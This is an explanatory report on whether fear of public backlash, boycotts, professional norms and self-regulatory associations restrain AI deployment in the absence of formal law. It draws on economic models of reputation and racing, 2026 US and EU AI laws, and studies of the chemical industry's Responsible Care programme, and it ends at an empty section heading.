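# Can fear of public backlash restrain AI deployment without formal rules?

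## How public anger can cost a company that deploys AI

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes delay, narrow or withdraw a product because customers, employees or others in their field object, even though no law requires it. On a smaller scale, some lawyers, illustrators and doctors keep AI out of work that their colleagues would respect less if it used AI. Governments can take longer to legislate if this restraint is dependable. But it may cover only the harms that make people angry, or last only until a competitor ignores the objections, and the remaining harms would then need another remedy.

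Backlash is public anger at a company's or person's conduct that is strong enough to threaten them with losses. Anger alone doesn't restrain them, since people can dislike a company for years and still buy from it. The restraint comes from reputational cost, which is the loss of sales, staff, investors, partners or standing when others think worse of a company or person. Fear of backlash is the expectation of that cost. Before a launch, managers weigh what a feature would earn against the chance that people will find out about it, object, and act. If a feature would bring in $10 million and has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a $100 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million, so the company goes ahead. The chance of exposure matters as much as the size of the outcry, and it may be close to zero for harms that nobody outside the company can see.

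### Channels of reputational cost

Angry customers can leave, as the boycott of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, encouraged them to do. This requires customers who know which company is responsible and have an alternative, and for much of AI neither condition holds. A job applicant whose CV passes through an AI screening system did not choose the vendor and usually does not know its name. The vendor's customer is the employer, who may be satisfied with the system.

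Staff can refuse work, protest or resign. AI companies compete for a small pool of experienced researchers, so a resignation can be expensive, and an employee who leaves may tell outsiders what the company is doing. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lost staff in 2026 after Google signed a contract that lets the US Department of Defense use its models in classified work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported in October that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had left over the company's military contracts. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch had resigned earlier that month over similar concerns, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), a Chinese account of BBC interviews with technology workers. Alex Turner, another researcher at the laboratory, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* an internal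 effort to make signing the deal more damaging for Google. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but it then quietly signed.

Staff used the channel open to them, but the contract still went through. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection signed similar agreements, as 王 notes, which leaves an engineer who objects with fewer places to go. Google's contract does exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. That clause could be a concession, meaning a change in conduct or only in wording that a company makes in response to public pressure, but Google's lawyers might have wanted it anyway. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and that, in principle, she could never criticise Google in her lifetime. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns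 and strict policies against retaliation. Where employees are afraid to speak, outsiders have little means of telling whether three resignations are a sign of wide discontent or account for all of it.

Investors can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and reduces the wealth of executives who own its stock. But it is hard to tell why investors sell. Within days of the US midterm elections of November 2026, technology shares went through a $2.5 trillion sell-off. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, ties the fall to the new Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers, and adds that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. On that reading, investors were reacting to the prospect of new policy, not to anything a particular company had done.

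Business partners can withdraw, and losing one large partner may hurt a company more than losing many thousands of customers. In February 2020, a few weeks after press reports about Clearview AI caused an outcry, Apple disabled the company's developer account. Clearview sold police forces a face-recognition search engine built from photographs copied off the web. Apple said Clearview had broken its rules on distributing apps, so the outcry may only have drawn Apple's attention to the breach.

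Disapproval from peers can damage an organization's reputation before it affects its finances. In April 2018, more than fifty AI researchers announced that they would stop working with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that the laboratory it had opened with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems would develop autonomous weapons. The threat was serious because a university depends on collaborators much as a company depends on sales. The researchers called off the boycott within days, after KAIST's president assured them that the university would not build such weapons, but they had little means of checking that assurance.

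### Backlash, the threat of law, and products that fail

When a company retreats, public anger is only one of the possible reasons, and news reports often run several together.

Fear of backlash restrains a company when a product is lawful and works as intended, but managers hold back because of what customers, staff or others would do. If this fear is the cause, the company should pull back after publicity, and its restraint should weaken once attention moves elsewhere or rivals deploy similar products without consequences.

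The threat of law is the chance that lawmakers, regulators or courts will act if a company does not restrain itself, even if no rule exists yet. A company moved by this threat will tend to time its changes to bills, hearings and lawsuits, and may limit them to places where legislators are active. The threat can also weaken while public feeling stays the same. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department challenged in court. The state rewrote the Act before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new text removes "many important safety and testing requirements." If a company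 in Colorado dropped its safety tests that summer, an observer might conclude that the public had stopped caring, when the company had simply lost a legal reason for caution.

A company may also withdraw an AI system because it makes too many errors, costs too much to run, or attracts too few users, even if nobody outside has noticed. The company's stated reason can be misleading, because announcing that it listened to the public sounds better than admitting that a product failed, and a company that has given in to critics may prefer to call its retreat a technical pause. If the same product comes back once its error rate has fallen, the errors were probably the main reason for the withdrawal.

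A single case seldom shows whether a system's errors, public anger or a regulator made a company withdraw it, because each tends to set off the next. In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain installs cameras to recognise suspected shoplifters. The cameras pick out the wrong people, one of them goes to a newspaper, shoppers complain, a regulator writes to ask questions, and the chain takes the cameras down. There would have been no story without the errors, and the regulator might never have written without the story. The chain's press release would be weak evidence of the cause, since the chain would want to protect itself. The causes of Meta's withdrawal of an AI image feature are similarly hard to separate. Better evidence would come from comparing the same company in two places with different laws, or two companies with the same fault when only one made the news.

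The public record is also skewed. When fear of backlash keeps a product from being released, nobody gets angry and no journalist writes about it. Most known cases are therefore ones in which managers misjudged the reaction or decided to put up with it, so a count of famous scandals will understate how often fear restrains companies. Companies' own accounts overstate it, because a firm can claim credit for holding back a product it had little wish to sell.

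### Associations, codes, boycotts and professional norms

Public anger is diffuse, and people have built institutions to organise it or prevent it. One such institution is the self-regulatory association, which an industry sets up to write standards for its members and sometimes to check and punish them. Companies have a motive to form these associations because one member's misconduct can damage the industry's collective reputation.

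A code of conduct is a company's or profession's written statement of how it will behave. Many AI companies' codes consist of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required.

A boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a product to change a company's conduct. If enough people take part for long enough, it turns individual annoyance into a loss that managers can see in their sales figures.

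Professional norms are shared expectations about proper conduct in an occupation, which its members uphold through approval and disapproval. These norms work on individuals and can influence a journalist or a doctor whom no boycott would reach.

The AI industry's associations and pledges are only a few years old. Chemical makers, clothing brands, broadcasters and food companies have faced public anger for decades, so researchers have had time to check whether those companies kept their promises.

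### What the law requires in December 2026

Formal rules are laws, regulations and licence conditions that a public authority or court can enforce, and some now apply to AI. In the United States the main ones are state laws, and Congress has passed no statute that overrides them. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three laws, reports that Illinois's SB 315 starts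 on the same day with a filing requirement and adds published frameworks and annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act is broader, covering everyday uses of AI, and is taking effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, its chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of the rest since August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because standards bodies had missed their deadlines.

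The three state laws don't cover most of what angers people about AI. They define catastrophic risk as a danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. Printing machine-written articles or replacing a call centre with a chatbot falls far below that threshold. The laws also exempt lawful activity of the federal government, including much of what the DeepMind engineers were protesting about. "Without formal rules" therefore means only that no rule made for AI forbids the conduct at that time and in that place. General law on fraud, copyright, negligence or discrimination may still apply, and a company's lawyers will consider it.

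California law now also imposes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A safety pledge that was voluntary in 2025 may therefore be enforceable in 2026 if the company wrote it into that framework. When a large laboratory keeps such a pledge now, part of the reason is that the attorney general can enforce it, so evidence from before 2026 better shows what reputation can do on its own. New York is preparing to enforce its own law too. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit in November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

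Disclosure laws could strengthen public pressure, because people can only be angry about what they know. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. But some required disclosures go only to officials. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records that California exempts incident reports from its public records act, so a company can report a serious incident in full and face no public reaction. Illinois will give the public more information from 2028, when large developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit.

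### Questions for the evidence

Whatever the evidence, whether a model, an audit, a sales series or a case history, four questions decide how much it counts for.

- **Did conduct change?** An apology, a new set of principles or a renamed product may calm the public while the company carries on as before.
- **For how long?** Companies can weaken or drop a limit after announcing it, a step called loosening, and they may do it after the journalists have gone. A study that stops after three months will miss it.
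- **For which harms?** Anger gathers most easily around harms with a recognisable victim and a recognisable culprit. Slow harms, or harms spread thinly over millions of people, may never produce a protest.
- **What did rivals do?** If a competitor picks up the business that one company gave up, the harm continues under another name. Had Google turned the Pentagon down in 2026, seven other companies had agreements of the same kind.

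## What models of reputation and competition predict

Much of the cost of backlash comes later, as customers who left keep buying from someone else, but the launch decision described earlier included only a one-time cost. Whether managers hold back therefore depends on how much the company stands to earn in future years and how much they care about those earnings. Economists have modelled this choice since at least the early 1980s, and several groups have recently adapted these models to AI.

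### One company and its customers

Suppose a company can skip a round of safety tests and save an amount s today. With probability q the shortcut comes to light, and from the next period on the company loses a share λ of its profit per period, π, for good. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a dollar next period is worth to the company now. A permanent loss of one dollar per period is then worth δ/(1 − δ) dollars today, which is 9 if δ is 0.9 but only 4 if δ is 0.8. Restraint pays if

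s ≤ qλπδ/(1 − δ).

Suppose a company saves 2 by skipping the tests, earns a profit of 10 per period, and has an even chance of exposure, with a tenth of its profit at stake. If δ is 0.9, the expected loss from skipping the tests is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 × 9 = 4.5, which is more than 2, so the company runs them. If profit is 5 and δ is 0.8, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 4 = 1.0, and the company skips them, even though the public is just as angry and just as likely to find out.

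The condition is the same whether the company cuts the corner once or in every period until someone catches it. If the customers who left in the first case forget and come back after five periods, the expected loss falls from 4.5 to about 1.8 and the company skips the tests. If they stayed away for six periods, the loss would be just enough to stop it. Slower exposure has a similar effect. If the shortcut takes eight periods longer to come to light, the expected loss is about 1.9 in today's terms.

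In the classic version of this reasoning, reputation fails to keep a perfectly competitive firm honest even when q and λ are both 1. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, model a market where no courts enforce promises, managers place no value on honesty, and buyers freely tell one another everything. A firm that sells poor goods as good ones therefore loses every customer who would pay for quality. Under perfect competition it cheats anyway, because competition has pushed the price down to cost and future sales would earn it no more than it could earn elsewhere. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality they can check before purchase, so nobody supplies the better product.

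Firms deliver the quality they promise only if the price stays far enough above cost that the future profit they would lose by cheating exceeds the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler showed that such a price exists under fairly mild conditions. Sunk spending, such as advertising a brand, also helps keep firms honest, because a firm can earn it back only while buyers trust it.

Their model assumes that a firm that cheats cannot return to the industry under a new name. That is realistic for Google, but much less so for a small developer of AI apps, which can withdraw one app and release another. A laboratory that loses money today may still have a lot to lose, because π stands for the profit its owners expect later. But its δ may be low, because a start-up with nine months of cash has little reason to consider what customers will think in five years.

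### Why competition cuts both ways

Competition lowers π, and it also lowers δ if companies doubt that they will survive. But it raises λ, because angry customers can switch to a rival. The table shows three invented markets. In each, skipping tests saves 2 and the chance of exposure is one half.

| Market | Profit per period (π) | Share lost after exposure (λ) | Discount factor (δ) | Expected loss | Does restraint pay? |
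|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | 20 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.9 | No |
| A few rivals | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Many rivals with thin margins | 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.4 | No |

Different numbers would move the peak but not remove it. If no customer can leave, λ is zero, and if competition has eliminated all profit, π is zero. The expected loss is zero in both cases, so fear of backlash can restrain a company only between these extremes. Whether more competition strengthens or weakens that restraint therefore depends on how competitive the market already is.

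Because λ measures lost profit, it can stay near zero for the job-screening vendor described earlier, no matter how many applicants resent its system. λ is much higher for a consumer chatbot with several close substitutes, provided that users hear about the misconduct and believe it.

### Users who rely on the press

The formula takes the chance of exposure as given, but exposure requires someone to report the problem and someone to pay attention. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a model of companies and users with no government. Companies choose between a safe product, which costs extra to make, and an unsafe one. Users follow one of four rules: never use AI, always use it, follow a careless news outlet whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss, or follow a reliable outlet, which takes a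 little money or effort.

Each user meets one company at a time. The table below shows each side's payoffs under one set of values that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues simulated. A company earns 0.4 when someone uses its product and pays an extra 0.2 to make it safe. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The reliable outlet is right 90% of the time and costs its readers 0.05.

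| User's rule | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Company's payoff if safe | Company's payoff if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Always use | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Follow the careless outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Follow the reliable outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Against the first three kinds of user, a company does better by 0.2 if it makes the unsafe product. Only readers of the reliable outlet reward safety, by 0.12. So safe development pays only if those readers are common enough to outweigh everyone else. Write c for the extra cost of safety, b for what a company earns from each use, and r for the chance that a reliable report is correct. Subtracting the payoff of unsafe companies from that of safe ones gives the condition that the share of users who follow reliable reports must exceed

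c/((2r − 1)b).

With r at 0.9 and b at 0.4, the required share of users reading the reports is 31% if safety costs 0.1 and 62.5% if it costs 0.2. If safety costs more than 0.32, it is not enough for every user to read every report. An outlet that is right half the time (r = 0.5) has no effect at any readership, because the denominator is zero.

In simulations that started with equal numbers of each type, cooperation (safe products that people use) collapsed below that ceiling, once safety cost more than roughly 0.25, because readers never came close to being the whole population. It also collapsed when the reliable outlet cost its readers more than about 0.35, or when its reports were too often wrong. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then set both costs at 0.1 and tried a grid of about 1.17 million starting mixes of users and companies. In 38.6% of them, the market ended with every company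 unsafe and nobody using the products, though this percentage is not a forecast for any real market. In a second version, with 100 users and 50 companies that occasionally tried a new strategy at random, markets that began in the collapsed state recovered.

Where cooperation survived, it went in cycles because users' best choice depends on how many products are safe. At the table's values, reading the reliable outlet is the best choice only when between about 30% and 88% of products are safe. Below 30%, users do better to avoid AI altogether, so companies have no reason to pay for safety. Above 88%, the risk is too low to justify the cost of reading reports, so users adopt products without checking. Companies that cut corners then earn more than careful ones, unsafe products spread, and users return to the outlet once enough people have been hurt. A long quiet period after a scandal may therefore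 reflect lasting reform, or only a phase of the cycle when users have stopped checking.

The largest gap in the model is that it includes harm only to users, who can refuse the product. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues list harms this leaves out, including copyright violations, biased decisions that harm minority groups, and polarisation of opinion. An artist whose work a company used for training cannot punish the company by refusing its product, and no user in the model would refuse it on the artist's behalf. The model also assumes that each user has one news source, with no political or commercial bias.

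Journalists, too, need a reason to investigate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models commentators as a fourth self-interested group beside users, developers and regulators. Commentators can investigate, at a cost, and reach the right verdict, or they can guess and risk embarrassment. Investigating is worthwhile if the share of users who listen, times the chance that a guess is wrong, times the reputational stake (the credit for being right plus the penalty for being wrong), exceeds the cost. If guesses are wrong half the time, the stake is 2 and every user listens, investigating is worthwhile at any cost below 1. If only half the users listen, the limit falls to 0.5. A shrinking audience can therefore end careful reporting even if nobody has lost interest in AI safety.

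In a model by Balabanova and colleagues, when commentators always reported truthfully on developers, users trusted the reports, developers built safe products, and regulators stopped regulating because they had no violations left to catch. When commentators reported on regulators instead, regulation survived. Public scrutiny could replace rules or support them, depending on its target. The first result depends on the generous assumption that truthful reports reach users who will act on them before any harm occurs. When commentators had to choose whether to investigate and had little reputation at stake, truthful reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

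### A reputation that rivals share

People often cannot tell which company built the system that harmed them, so they blame "AI". The loss from one company's shortcut then falls on the whole industry, a possibility that Klein and Leffler set aside in a footnote. In the first worked example, a shortcut saved 2 and carried an expected loss of 4.5. If the public spreads the blame evenly over ten companies, the company that takes the shortcut bears only 0.45, so it still gains. The industry loses 4.5 for each shortcut that saves 2, and all ten companies would be better off if none took one. With two companies, the responsible company's share is 2.25, just enough to deter it, but with three its share is 1.5, less than the 2 it saves.

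An industry's reputation creates a free-rider problem because each company benefits from it whether or not it helps to earn it. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this the reputation commons problem in a 2002 book chapter, by analogy with a shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, traces the problem to outsiders who may be unable to judge how a company performs or to tell it from its competitors. If they can do both, they punish the worst companies and reward the best, and no company needs an association to protect it. If they can do neither, they tend to target large, visible companies, and may even single out a company that publishes its own record, because it has given them something to examine.

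Under those conditions a careful company has two poor options. It can improve alone and get little credit, or it can join a self-regulatory association and try to raise everyone's standing. An association has few ways to punish members, because competition law limits what rivals may do to one another and a member that dislikes a penalty can resign. Membership also works as insurance, since a company can argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. This attracts companies that expect accidents. The result is adverse selection, in which the worst performers join because membership improves their image. Lenox tested this reasoning on data from the chemical industry, which the next section examines.

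However, Lenox reports a result by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Na Li Dawson that some companies will keep a scheme going while the rest free-ride, as long as membership costs the members less than the regulation that would follow its collapse. The members would presumably be the largest companies, which have the most to lose.

An industry's reputation may also depend more on its worst member than on its average. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that this pattern is becoming more common. If that is right, a leading AI laboratory that already runs many safety tests would gain little by adding another, and would do better to help a careless competitor start testing.

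A group's past conduct also affects its members' reputations for a long time. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models a group whose members' records outsiders can see only in part. An employer estimates a member's honesty from that person's record and the group's past. Outsiders would ignore the group's reputation if they could see every record, and members would have no reason to behave honestly if outsiders could see none. When outsiders see part of each record, an honest group stays honest because people trust newcomers, who then have a good reputation to protect.

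Tirole then supposed that the gains from corruption jump for one period and everyone cheats. Those people now have tainted records and little reputation left to protect, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have clean records, but outsiders cannot tell them from the tainted majority and treat them with the same suspicion. Honesty brings newcomers too little benefit for too long, so they cheat as well, and the group stays corrupt after every original offender has left. A one-period crackdown does not reverse the damage. Restoring trust takes a minimum number of periods without corruption, though Tirole notes that this asymmetry comes from an example and that he has no general proof of it.

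Applied to AI, the argument implies that public anger can become so indiscriminate that it stops restraining anyone. A new company that the public already distrusts because of what others did has less to lose from a shortcut than the first companies had. The same could happen inside a profession. If editors assume that every illustrator secretly uses image generators, an illustrator who abstains gets no credit for it.

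### Companies in a race

Besides affecting what a company loses after exposure, competition affects what it gains from the shortcut, the s in the formula, because time saved on safety can decide who launches first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams and with more enmity between them, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. Less obviously, the risk also rises as the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

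This is in tension with the case for transparency, because in the models of customers and journalists, reputation restrains companies better when more information is public. But information about a company's safety practices helps outsiders punish shortcuts, while information about how close it is to its next breakthrough helps rivals judge how hard to push. A disclosure rule could require companies to publish their safety practices but not their progress, although a detailed account of safety tests on an unreleased model will usually reveal something about its abilities.

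In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described the choice between care and speed as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all take care but each gains by cutting corners. A company should take care if it expects a higher payoff from doing so than from cutting corners, given how likely it thinks its rival is to take care. They list five things that favour care: more trust in the rival, a bigger gain when both take care, a smaller loss from being the only careful one, a smaller gain from cutting corners when the rival is careful, and a worse result when both cut corners. Backlash affects the last two by lowering the payoff from cutting corners, whether or not the rival takes care.

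Whether backlash restrains two competing companies can depend on how much each trusts the other to take care. Suppose each earns 3 if both take care and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 4 and the careful one loses 1. Without backlash, each company does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both earn 1 instead of 3. Now suppose backlash costs k to any company that cuts corners, and let p be the probability a company assigns to its rival taking care. Taking care is the better choice if k is greater than 2 − p. A company certain that its rival will take care will do the same if backlash would cost it more than 1, but one certain that its rival will cut corners will take care only if the cost is more than 2. If backlash costs 1.5, a company will take care only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

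Public anger too weak to stop a race already under way may therefore still be strong enough to prevent one from starting. But a single company unaffected by public anger can lead its rivals to abandon restraint. If one company sells only to buyers who don't care about the harm, the others will expect it to cut corners, so p falls to zero and the backlash needed to restrain them rises from just over 1 to more than 2. A laboratory that refused a military contract while its competitors signed would be in the same position as those other companies.

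Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also gain from being first, yet do not race to the bottom on safety. They attribute this to regulation, liability and the market, which together have raised the minimum level of safety. They doubted that AI had the same safeguards, because customers could not judge the systems, much of the harm fell on third parties, and little regulation was aimed at AI. The state and European laws described above have weakened the last point since 2019. They also grant that their pessimism depends on a real first-mover advantage, which late entrants in other industries have often overcome, and that companies cooperate more easily when they interact repeatedly than when they interact once.

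*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models how much voluntary commitments could add. Two teams race towards a large prize. An unsafe team moves v times as fast as a safe one, but at the end it loses everything with some probability, the disaster risk. When the prize is much larger than earnings along the way, two safe teams each expect half of it. Two unsafe teams go faster and so collect more prizes in a given time, but only if no disaster strikes. The pair does better if both teams are safe when the disaster risk exceeds 1 − 1/v. Individual teams settle on safety only above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v), because each of them also gains by overtaking a safe rival.

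If recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), the thresholds are a 33% and a 78% chance that a reckless team loses everything. Below 33%, speed is better for both teams, and both choose it. Above 78%, the danger to themselves is enough to make them careful. Between the thresholds, the teams are in the dilemma, where both would gain from care but neither chooses it. This range includes cases where a reckless team is more likely than not to lose everything.

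Han and colleagues then let teams sign a mutual pledge of safety before they start. A team that signs and cheats gets a penalty that slows it down. A team that declines to sign can be reckless without penalty, but cautious teams drop their own precautions when they face it, so it cannot exploit them. In the simulations, pledges with penalties made teams safer in the dilemma band without suppressing the low-risk racing that benefited both teams. A penalty on all risk-taking, pledged or not, suppressed that racing too. When punishing a cheat set the punisher back as much as the cheat, teams that signed and cheated began to appear. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to the cheat's public reputation could serve as the penalty.

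Backlash could work well as the penalty for breaking an agreement, since a broken promise is easier to report than a vague failure of care. But the model has two limitations. First, it counts only the two teams' interests, so a disaster loses the reckless team its prize but does not harm bystanders. If harm to the public is included, care becomes the better choice at much lower risks, where neither team has any reason to sign an agreement. Second, the model needs a penalty that reliably follows a breach. Askell and colleagues warn that real agreements on responsible development may be too unclear for anyone to say who broke them. California's penalty for breaching a published safety framework supplies part of what is missing, but the largest developers must publish a framework, whereas the model depends on teams being free to decline.

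### Activists and lawmakers

Customers, journalists and rivals mostly respond to what a company has already done, whereas activists choose their targets deliberately. The political economist David Baron coined the term "private politics" for campaigns that try to change a company's conduct without going through government. In these campaigns, activists make a demand, threaten harm if the company refuses, and offer relief if it agrees. The relief matters as much as the threat, because a company has no reason to give in if it expects the protests to continue anyway.

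In the first formula, an activist group tries to raise the chance of exposure, q, or the share of profit at stake, λ. Suppose two companies with equal profits each save 2 by cutting the same corner. For a well-known consumer brand λ is 0.03, so with the other values as in the first example its expected loss is 1.35. For a supplier that sells only to other businesses λ is 0.005, and the expected loss is about 0.23. The group must raise λ by about half to change the brand's conduct, but about ninefold to change the supplier's. A group with a small budget will therefore go after the brand even if the supplier does more harm, which helps explain why a campaign's target is a poor guide to which companies behave worst.

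The company, too, can choose whether to meet the demand in full at a cost of 2 or offer new wording at a cost of 0.2. If the group and its supporters can't tell the two apart, the company will offer the wording. Companies will therefore tend to make real concessions only where outsiders can check them, as they can when a product disappears from a website.

A company may also hold back to make a law less likely. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the standard model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Members of the public would benefit from a strict rule, but organising to get it takes effort. Companies move first, and if they restrain themselves enough, the further gain from a rule is no longer worth the effort of campaigning for it, so no law follows.

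Suppose a strict rule is worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it costs 3. If campaigns always succeed, companies must offer restraint worth 7 to keep the public from organising. If a campaign has only an even chance of success, restraint worth 4 is enough, because an even chance of gaining the remaining 6 is worth 3, the cost of the campaign. At a 30% chance, companies don't need to offer anything. The public wants the rule equally in all three cases, but voluntary restraint falls from 7 to 0 as the campaign's chance of success falls.

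On this account, people who accept voluntary restraint instead of a law are no worse off, because they could have campaigned for the law and chose not to. This holds only if they can judge what the restraint is worth. A company that passes off weak measures as strong ones avoids both the law and real restraint. Free riding is also a problem here, since a law would bind every company in the industry and each would rather the others made the effort to prevent it.

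### Predictions to test

The models simplify heavily, and several of their numbers are inventions. They still make claims that evidence could contradict.

1. Companies should give way more readily over products that consumers buy under a known brand and can replace than over systems sold to employers, police forces or governments. Harm to people who are not customers should cost a company little, a claim that share prices and company filings can test. Frequent retreats over harm to non-customers, with no law or large buyer involved, would count against the models.

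2. Restraint should be weakest at both ends of the range of competition. Loosening should follow a fall in profits or a rival's advance, even when public opinion has not moved.

3. Misconduct should return after quiet periods, and should return sooner where checking is expensive. If companies that reformed after a scandal are still behaving well years after the press lost interest, something other than fear of exposure is at work.

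4. An association that cannot inspect or expel its members should attract poor performers and do little to improve them. One with outside inspectors and real penalties should do better on both counts.

5. After one company's accident, its rivals' shares should fall if the public cannot tell the companies apart. If it can, the rivals should gain.

6. Companies that intend to cut corners should sign vague pledges and avoid precise ones that carry penalties. Breaches should cluster in the promises that outsiders cannot check.

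7. Boycotts should fall on the best-known companies more often than on the worst, and the concessions they win should be real mainly where outsiders can verify them.

8. A professional norm against using AI should weaken once members believe that most of their colleagues break it in secret, whatever the true number is.

9. Restraint meant to forestall a law should stop while the law is still possible, once its chances are too poor for a campaign to be worth the cost. Restraint that comes from fear of customers should outlast that point.

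## Studies of industry associations that police their own members

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The most damaging event was the December 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), responded with a programme called Responsible Care. It is one of the most closely studied cases of an industry policing itself under public pressure, and a good test of the prediction that an association without inspectors or penalties will attract poor performers and do little to improve them.

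Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what procedures to have but set no targets for results. A company could satisfy the waste-reduction rule by using less office paper. Each year its chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association, and no outsider had to check it. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it. By 2000 the association had expelled nobody.

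### Pollution inside and outside the scheme

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether members of a chemical industry association cut their toxic emissions faster than other companies. They could compare the two groups because US law has required larger factories to report these emissions since 1987, whether or not they belong to an association. The study followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

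King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of the same size and industry in the same year.

Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that method uses only companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The data therefore provide no evidence of a benefit and weak evidence of harm.

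The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and improved faster after 1990 than before. The acceleration came from non-members, while members continued at their earlier pace. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that chemical companies were cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). If so, backlash did restrain polluters, but their association added little to its effect. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have helped indirectly, by turning critics' attention to the companies outside it.

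Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, or have already made the cheapest improvements. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to address the underlying problem that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted each company's membership partly from the characteristics of its other plants, which might push a company to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. Their assumption would fail if a company with several dirty plants manages all of them badly, and the method would then wrongly attribute the effect of bad management to membership.

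### Which companies join

Members were larger than non-members, did more of their business in chemicals, and had names that more business students recognised. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members were also dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and were more common in the dirtier lines. This pattern is consistent with adverse selection, although King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

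Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes to see whether a scheme's design affects who joins, using data on more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting companies were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided disproportionately attracting the more polluting companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. With only four programmes, some other difference between the industries could explain this pattern, and Lenox offers the expulsion explanation as speculation.

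### Accidents and share prices

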